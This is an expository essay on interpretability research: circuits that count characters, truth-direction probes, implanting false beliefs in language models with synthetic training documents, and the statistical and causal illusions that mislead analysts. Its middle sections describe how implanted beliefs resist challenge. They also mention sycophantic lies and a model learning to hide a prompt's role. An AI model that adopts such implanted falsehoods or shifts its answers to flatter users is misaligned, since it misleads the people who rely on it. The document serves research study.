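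Tracing the circuit also helped the researchers find ordinary text that misleads the model. Some heads that measure line length normally connect one line break with the previous one. In records of code changes, they sometimes connect it with the symbols "@@" instead, since it may make sense to measure a line from there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line lengths, these heads partly switched to it and the model became less likely to break the line.

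They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, mainly symbols from computer code, disrupted that prediction much more. The disruption was correlated with how much the pair drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

The model seems to misrepresent the length of the line. It uses the length to work out whether the next word fits, and in ordinary prose only the length since the last line break gives the right answer. If fitting words into lines is the right description of the circuit's task, this use provides a standard for judging the state wrong. Without that standard, someone could say that the state correctly represents "characters since the last line break or @@", much as a state might mean "face or face-like socket".

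### What the geometry can settle

In both circuits, the order of the states matches the order of what they represent. Neighbouring headings correspond to neighbouring bump positions, and neighbouring counts correspond to nearby points on the curve. On structural theories of content, a correspondence like this is part of what makes the states representations.

The shape alone is not enough to identify what the activity represents. The ring looks the same after any rotation, so its shape doesn't show which position means north. Gurnee and colleagues also note that similar curves occur for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. We know that the bump concerns heading because the fly's turns move it, and that the curve concerns the number of characters because the length of each token moves the model's activity along it.

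The comparison further narrows what the activity could represent. If EPG and FC2 activity together determine which way the fly turns, their angles must use the same reference directions. Likewise, the model can compute the remaining space only if the count and the width use the same units. But an error shared by both quantities would not show up in the comparison. If the model overestimated both the count and the width by three characters, it would still break the line in the right place.

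A tidier shape doesn't guarantee better performance either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes another language model whose character counts already followed a helix fairly well, with an R² of 0.69. Training the model to match an ideal helix raised this to 0.93, and its line breaks were then off by 7.3 characters. Training it on the line-breaking task raised the R² only to 0.73 but reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

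The bump's position may also be only part of what the activity represents. In *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, Basnak, Kutschireiter and Okubo (2025) found that more informative cues make the fly's bump narrower and higher. Two bumps at the same position can therefore represent headings that differ in reliability.

### What the circuits leave out

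A circuit diagram of a language model describes a simplified replacement for the model. Features reproduce the model's activations only approximately, and researchers can't assign the remainder to any step in the diagram. If the remainder affects the answer, the diagram is missing a cause. Ten features closely reproduce the curve for the average character counts, with slight kinks. The researchers also made their edits in the original model, so the evidence that the model uses the count doesn't depend on the replacement being exact.

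The count may not be fully separate from the line width, though. Of three features active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responds at every width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. The labels that software assigns to features can hide such differences. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that in other models these labels often fail to describe what a feature does in counting.

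Gurnee and colleagues list several parts of the process that they didn't trace. They don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might take the longest or average the most recent. They also don't know how it handles words made of several tokens or uncertainty about the count. They think the final decision involves more than the weighted sum they found.

In the fly, the main open question is where the goal comes from. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, so the memory of that goal may be stored in the connections to these cells rather than in their activity. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports that flies kept their goal even after twelve hours without a visual cue. Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of other cell types that are also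 anatomically suited to represent a goal.

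## Evidence across many uses: does a language model believe it?

The only known use of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is to decide when to break a line. A belief should have many uses. For example, a commuter who believes the last train leaves at 17:40 sets out at 17:25, says "17:40" when a colleague asks, and turns down a meeting that ends at 17:30.

The commuter can also represent the same proposition without believing it. They might suppose that the train leaves at 17:40 and work out whether they could still make the meeting, or they might remember an unreliable colleague giving that time. In each case some state has the content "the train leaves at 17:40", and a decoder might read it as well as it would read the belief. But a commuter who is only supposing this doesn't leave at 17:25 to catch the train.

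Language models learn from text full of fiction, mistakes and quotations, so the same confusion arises easily with them. A state that responds to "The Earth is flat" could encode that people often write this sentence, that the current story treats it as true, or that the sentence is false. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore hold that belief requires both internal representation and a robust set of dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models meet the first requirement but consider the second an open question, which depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

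### A log of a model's thoughts

Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to work out a model's attitudes from its mechanisms. This requires identifying both the proposition and the model's attitude to it. The concepts "kill" and "humans" occur in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", so knowing which concepts are active doesn't identify the proposition. And a system that represents lenders turning down some group of people may believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

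Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

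Existing methods provide parts of such a log at best. In one experiment, researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Decoders test only for propositions that a researcher thought of in advance, and fitting a decoder requires knowing which propositions are true. Features like the ones for "rabbit" can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, but if the features for "Australia" and "hot" are both active, the model isn't necessarily representing Australia as hot. Some models write out their reasoning in whole sentences before they answer, but these sentences often leave out or misreport what led to the answer.

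*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the more basic objection that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. A commuter who reaches the platform at 17:40 may believe the train leaves then and be happy to jump on at the last second, or believe it leaves at 17:45 and like to have five minutes to spare. If the evidence fits both, the entry in the log depends on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

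A question or a swap would probably settle the matter for these two commuters, and Chalmers allows evidence from inside the system. But an interpreter has to make some choices before running any experiment. If a model plays a flat-earther for an hour, the interpreter must decide whether to log "believes that the Earth is flat" or "pretends that the Earth is flat", and what distinguishes the two. Chalmers expects disputes about what really counts as belief to be partly about words, and is willing to define new attitudes that suit AI systems better. The abstract concludes that researchers must either defend strict constraints on interpretation or give up this way of assigning attitudes.

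### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose constraints of this kind. They ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. A candidate state should meet four standards, each to a reasonable degree.

The first standard is that the beliefs a decoder reads from the model's state should mostly be true on subjects the model ought to know about. Otherwise they can't help explain why the model does so well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining. But researchers can apply this standard only to settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties the decoder might be tracking instead, such as "true and easy to check online" or "true and believed by most Westerners".

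Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together. If the decoder finds belief in "Paris is in France", it should find disbelief in "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident of both. Properties other than belief can meet this standard too, such as being true in a consistent piece of fiction.

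Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model might represent truth differently in each subject, but then researchers could not read its beliefs about a new one.

The last standard is use. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher pushes its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending something else, such as a newspaper. This kind of edit is harder to evaluate than an edit to Othello-GPT's board, because the effect a belief should have depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth, but they say different things.

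### The search for a truth direction

These standards grew out of the failure of earlier decoders on negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained decoders that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the decoders on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the decoders had trained on other negated sentences.

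A decoder could do well on the first kind of sentence and fail on the second if, for example, it detected only whether the city and the country belong together.

| Sentence | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The two columns agree on sentences without "not" and are opposite on sentences with it, so a decoder that reads the match would get every negated sentence wrong. Truth depends on the match and the negation as the staircase lamp depends on its two switches, so the model needs a further step to compute truth.

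Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, decoders trained on plain statements about cities classified other plain statements almost perfectly, but up to layer 10 they got nearly all negated statements wrong. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while one that ignores "not" accounted for about 10%. The two were equal by layer 12, and the second accounted for more in the middle layers. The model seems to work out the truth of a sentence gradually across layers, and a decoder fitted to too early a layer reads something other than truth.

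Training on both kinds of sentence also helps, as it did with comparisons of numbers. Garg reports that in two Llama 2 models, decoders trained on plain and negated statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, compared with 50% for a decoder given only the wording. These results meet the accuracy standard well and the coherence standard much better than the early decoders did.

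The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained decoders on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, decoders trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these decoders did little better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A decoder trained on all the data did well on all of it, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of truth didn't find it.

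The failure may be partly due to the label "lie", which is correct only if the model still believes its first answer after a user with a doctorate in mathematics has disagreed. If the user has persuaded the model, a decoder that reads belief should not detect a lie. Ying and colleagues also tested a case where the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counts as the lie. A decoder that read only truth would be wrong about nearly all of these statements. Their decoder scored close to chance, so it was reading neither plain truth nor honesty.

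Decoders are also limited by what the model can work out. Poulis and colleagues found that decoders trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that, in small language models, a single direction falls further behind a full linear decoder as the share of facts the model can't produce grows. *Social Priors* (2026), however, describes a truth direction that survived considerable retraining. Researchers fitted it once, then tested it in 15 versions of the model, each of which they had trained to accept one of several rival accounts of the world. It still ranked true statements above false ones at least 94% of the time.

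Causal tests give the least support to a general truth direction. In an early test, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and found that shifting its internal state along their truth direction changed its answer. This shows that the model uses the direction in some way, but a state that only prepared the answer "true" would pass the same test. Ying and colleagues instead asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type. Pushing the model's state along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while pushing it along general directions lowered them by about 7%.

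Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture that a decoder can read but the model doesn't use as a unit. If so, the direction meets the first three standards fairly well but fails the fourth.

A truth direction may also track the role a model is playing instead of what it believes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happens to claims that the conversation is about, while the representation of general knowledge mostly changes little. The model's beliefs may have changed, or it may be playing a role that the conversation suggested. Telling these apart requires examining how the model uses the claim elsewhere.

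### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe something false and then measured how closely the result resembled ordinary knowledge. A false claim is useful because the model can't have learned it from its original training, so any sign of belief must come from the attempt to implant it or from the model's guesswork.

They used 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about earlier events that the model could have read about. A third set sounded plausible but was technically wrong, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance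 instead of the square.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact:

1. They had another model write 20 persuasive instructions that presented the fact as true, and kept the most effective one.
2. They used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake.
3. They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

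The first group of tests measured whether the model used the fact in other tasks. For the cake temperature, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, advice on safety in bakery kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should give a higher estimate. Models given the persuasive instruction and models trained on documents usually answered as if the false fact were true, though less reliably when it was blatantly false. Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up one consequence of the fact and missed the rest.

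The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. The researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given only the instruction often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, citing details from the invented documents.

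Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the implanted beliefs, and the model reversed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers say this may be because nobody has trained these models to question what they already believe.

In one control, which helps distinguish supposing from believing, the researchers told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, much as a believer would, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Two other tests changed the training itself. Warnings at the top of the training documents that their contents were false weakened only the blatantly false beliefs. By contrast, a model trained on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend no longer asserted the fact once those instructions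 were removed.

### What the implants looked like inside

Slocum and colleagues also fitted a truth decoder to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. Whether a false fact was implanted by the instruction or by the documents, the decoder usually classified it as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Yet it was the models given the instruction that abandoned the false fact when challenged. This kind of decoder therefore can't distinguish a firm belief from something the model has accepted for the length of a conversation.

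In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each decoder on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a decoder couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training.

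The decoders identified most of the false facts. They missed every fact about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. All the missed facts had been implanted with documents. The result for later events is less impressive because the model had no contrary knowledge to overcome. It even tended to favour the false versions before it was trained on the documents, since the researchers had picked surprising real events.

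If a decoder can pick out an implanted fact, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One of these decoders partly detected whether the text seemed ordinary, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The decoder also responded to hypothetical situations, which is more suggestive because it could mean that the model treats some implanted facts a little like suppositions.

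The gravity example shows why a single yes or no can be the wrong answer to whether a model believes something. After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it recognised the law as false. The model therefore believed the law in one setting if the standard is use, but had no settled belief if the standard is coherence.

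Implanted beliefs also tend to be too prominent. A person who believes that cakes bake at 350°F doesn't bring it up when discussing careers in health policy. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned their implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Adding web pages to the training data and a special marker to the start of each synthetic document largely fixed this, but the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than they did before training.

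Together, the results are good evidence that training on documents can produce something that functions like a belief, at least for plausible facts. They provide much less evidence about which internal state is the belief. The training could change weights throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the state the decoder reads is the one that guides the answers.

### When the test becomes the target

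Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe new false facts without retraining it for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting a marked statement of the relevant fact before each document. They hoped the model would then believe any fact placed in the same position. They counted an answer as belief if it was consistent with the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source.

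On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the original model's belief rate was 0.09, because it nearly always said where the information came from. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was more likely to abandon a belief when the user pushed back than a model trained separately on a single fact.

The researchers then rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate in several tests, but they warn that it also made those tests harder to trust. A model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe the fact.

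They therefore also looked inside the model, using a method that estimates which words a middle layer's state makes more likely. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained models, these words came up about as rarely for false facts as for true ones. The reward depended only on what the model wrote, so this internal change supports the researchers' interpretation. However, the trained models might still mark a claim as doubtful in some other way.

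### Using a map and checking it

In *Map Users and Mapmakers* (September 2026), Wu argued that even if a model passes all these tests for some fact, we need separate evidence for each of three other abilities: understanding the subject, learning more about it, and noticing its own mistakes.

Wu imagines two systems that store the same accurate map of six places and search it in the same way. Each can identify which places connect and find the shortest route between any two, including routes that nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections in a different environment, which has the same six places but connects them differently. One builds a new map, while the other keeps its old one. No question about the original map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

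The argument also supports some conclusions beyond the tests. If researchers know that a system searches outwards from the starting point one step at a time, and that its map is accurate, they can predict that it will find the shortest route between places they never tested. Evidence about the mechanism justifies this prediction, but only for route questions on that map.

Wu applies the same reasoning to Othello-GPT. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the edits to the model's internal representation of the board as evidence that language models build models of the world, and Wu accepts that claim for the game the model learned. It doesn't follow that the trained model could work out the rules of another game from a few examples, or remember them afterwards. It might be able to, but that would have to be tested.

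Detecting an error is another separate ability. If the stored map shows a passage that has since collapsed, a system that only searches the map will keep planning routes through it. To find the mistake, it would need to compare the map with reports from the place and decide which to trust. Similarly, most of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents could apply a false fact to tasks its inventors had never described, but usually couldn't identify the error when the researchers showed them a passage containing it and asked what was wrong.

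## Evidence from systems whose workings are known

When a decoder uses a language model's activity to tell whether statements are true, researchers have no answer key for checking whether the model represents truth. They can still find out how often a method misleads by testing it on systems where they know the right answer. If engineers designed the system, researchers can compare the results with the design. If the system contains nothing to find, as with a network with random weights, they can count the false positives. If a decoder can read departure times from 30 out of 100 random networks, reading them from a trained network is poor evidence that training put them there.

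### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped all 3,510 of its transistors (electrical switches) and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

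Jonas and Kording (2017) removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out basic operations that are not specific to any game, yet a similar result in a brain might suggest that some cells are specialised for a particular behaviour.

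But the transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, such as parts of an addition. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 into the third binary digit. A game that computes 3 + 1 while starting up needs this transistor, because in binary 11 + 01 = 100, but a game that only computes 2 + 1 doesn't, because 10 + 01 = 11. Removing the transistor stops only the first game, but any game that adds 3 and 1 would need it, whatever the game is about. Jonas and Kording think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but they point out that behaviours that use only one of a brain's operations are very hard to find.

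Recordings were misleading in a similar way. The researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as neurons in MT are tuned to a direction of motion. None of the five shown in the paper deals directly with brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

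Other methods gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. One tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers in use, influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of a circuit that work independently. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes.

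Brains differ from chips in ways that might make these failures irrelevant to neuroscience. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and receive far more inputs than a transistor does. Brains evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of a processor, which would make tuning more informative. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from the chip, but they argue that most of the differences make it easier to understand than a brain, since it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

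Their reply is convincing when the only evidence is a tuning curve or a lesion. It weakens the case for MT less, because stimulating a site there pushed the monkey's choices towards the direction its cells preferred, and damage made the same judgement worse. The study didn't test whether switching on a "brightness" transistor would brighten a pixel. It also didn't include swaps, so it doesn't show how often those mislead.

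### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was related to the photographs. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If noise passes the threshold once in 1,000 tests, about ten out of 10,000 volumes will pass by chance.

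Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced the same kind of result with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. Several patterns of activation were correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. These correlations were weak, and the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests. But a decoder trained on the same activations did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen.

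That second result can have a systematic cause. An untrained network still turns each word into its own arbitrary vector, so the average vector for a sentence depends on which words it contains. A decoder can learn that the vector for "terrible" tends to go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. Comparing the decoder's accuracy with guessing therefore doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from the words themselves and how much from the network's training.

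For that, Méloux and colleagues fit the same decoder to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for a p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

One test compared decoding from a trained BERT with decoding from 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 review sentences. The decoder beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained network, but its performance didn't differ significantly from its performance on the randomised copies at any layer, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. When the decoder had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the randomised copies, and the margin was much smaller than the margin over guessing.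 The other layers may still contain information about grammar. Much of that information comes in with the words and survives random processing, so the decoder can read it from either the trained network or a randomised copy.

The choice of control matters too. To study how well place coordinates could be decoded from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later processing. A decoder predicted coordinates from the word vectors alone with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after random processing. The trained model did slightly better than the randomised copies, and the difference was clear by its last layers. So training added something to the later layers, but most of the decoder's success came from the word vectors. A copy with every weight randomised would not have shown this, because its word vectors would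 have been random too.

### A swap that opens an unused route

Swaps were supposed to be safer than decoders, because a state that the network doesn't use should have no effect when someone changes it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can fail when researchers swap along a direction that mixes several units. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number:

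- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could change the output but is always 0. Swapping either h₁ or h₂ between two real inputs therefore leaves the output unchanged.

The researcher can next test the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. With an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the second run's value along this direction into the first run adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction held x. But the difference between the inputs came from h₁, and the swap passed it to h₂, which otherwise never carries it.

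The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Like Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the earlier example, it can complete a sentence about John and Mary with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. A computing step between them, in layer 8, seems to contribute little. It has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

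Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples of successful swaps, nevertheless found a direction in this step that seemed to hold the name's position. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | In the computing step | In the vector leaving layer 8 |
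|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping the step's whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. If the step held the position, that swap should have worked at least roughly as well as swapping one direction. In the vector leaving the layer, all three swaps had similar effects. After the researchers gave the step random weights, the search could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

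The same problem affects edits to facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model give the wrong answer to questions like where the Eiffel Tower is, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that swapping along one direction is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact in the model's weights. An edit that makes the model say the tower is in Rome therefore doesn't show that the changed weights had stored its location.

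### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search, which several of them had developed. They argue that a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part, because inputs vary the activations in many directions and not all of those directions need to affect later computation. The existence of such a part is then just a fact about the network's geometry.

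Their main example is h₃, the unit that actually carries x. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. This removes 80% of the effect, so by that standard h₃ would be an illusion too.

The 80% loss occurs only if the researcher leaves the connected part at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and rescaling turns both candidates into it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%. Either way, this network is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction between the directions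 is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles.

The GPT-2 results are more informative, and the two groups got nearly the same numbers. Swapping along the direction in the computing step changed the model's answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% or more for the direction in the vector leaving layer 8. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, and add that a model's preference can halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

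On either reading, nobody should say that GPT-2's computing step holds the name's position. The disagreement matters more for a direction that has a large disconnected part and also changes the answer nearly every time. The reply's criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. In those experiments, the search learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it only had to find some way of producing one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

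### How gender can seem to control the verb

A direction can pass that test and still be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that has learned English subject-verb agreement, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They imagine adding one unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before.

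A point on a graph can show the relevant part of the model's state. Its horizontal position is the value of the gender unit, and its vertical position is the value along the direction that controls the verb, with "are" above zero and "is" below it. Suppose "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5). The two points have the same height because both subjects are singular.

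A horizontal swap moves a point sideways, which doesn't affect the verb, and a vertical swap does nothing because the heights are equal. But an alignment map can also swap positions along the diagonal between the two axes. The woman's point is 1.41 further along this diagonal than the man's, so the swap moves the man's point one unit right and one unit up, to (0, 0.5). The model now writes "The man next to the counter are".

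| Original subject | Subject copied in | Point after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Man | Woman | (0, 0.5) | are |
| Woman | Man | (0, −1.5) | is |
| Woman | Woman | (1, −0.5) | is |

The first three rows fit the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The last row doesn't, because the model's output there is the same as normal, and the model normally writes "is" after "the woman". Checking the model's normal behaviour would therefore show that this rule is wrong, but it wouldn't reveal the error in a rule that predicts that behaviour correctly and is wrong only about how the model produces it.

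A rotation can create only limited effects of this kind. The swap reads and writes along the same line, so the upward push is at most half of the distance between the genders. If both points were at a height of −3, a push of 1 would leave them well below zero. A linear map that can also stretch and skew the space doesn't have this limit, because it can read along one direction and push along another by any amount.

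Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates two classes of input, another controls the output, and inputs of the same class are similar enough that swaps between them don't change the output. The two directions can be unrelated. A rotation also works under stricter conditions. Researchers already knew that unrestricted maps always succeed, but linear maps had seemed much safer.

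The disconnected part of Makelov's example is a special case. The network may well use a parasite feature's separating direction for something else. For example, a real model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so removing directions that have no effect on anything would not remove the gender direction.

### Gender, addition and film reviews

In real models the researchers didn't have to add a unit. They trained a rotation followed by a stretch or skew in just two dimensions, using 400 pairs of sentences with masculine and feminine subjects. They tested Pythia-1B, a larger relative of the model in the experiment on places, on pairs kept out of training. Copying the subject's gender shifted the verb towards the form the absurd rule predicts.

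The effect also appeared in other models. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by roughly 12, so a plain rotation may not be safe either. Genuine grammatical number agreement in Pythia-1B gave a stronger effect, multiplying the odds by roughly 70.

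This parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. The second case is a hypothesis that a published benchmark had treated as plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A language model might likewise have an internal variable for whether to carry. If so, copying that variable's "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

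Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find the model's carry variable, but the more flexible map found a direction at layer 20 that passed the test on new sums. The researchers then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry signal change the answer by other amounts. In ordinary addition a carry always changes the answer by 10, so swapping a real carry variable should never turn 91 into 84. Yet the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 10.

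Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two dimensions that the map used may contribute slightly, but a model that never carried would get about 45% of random sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to more than 9. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have repaired some of the damage. They also don't conclude that the model has no carry variable, since it could represent one in a way that linear maps can't find.

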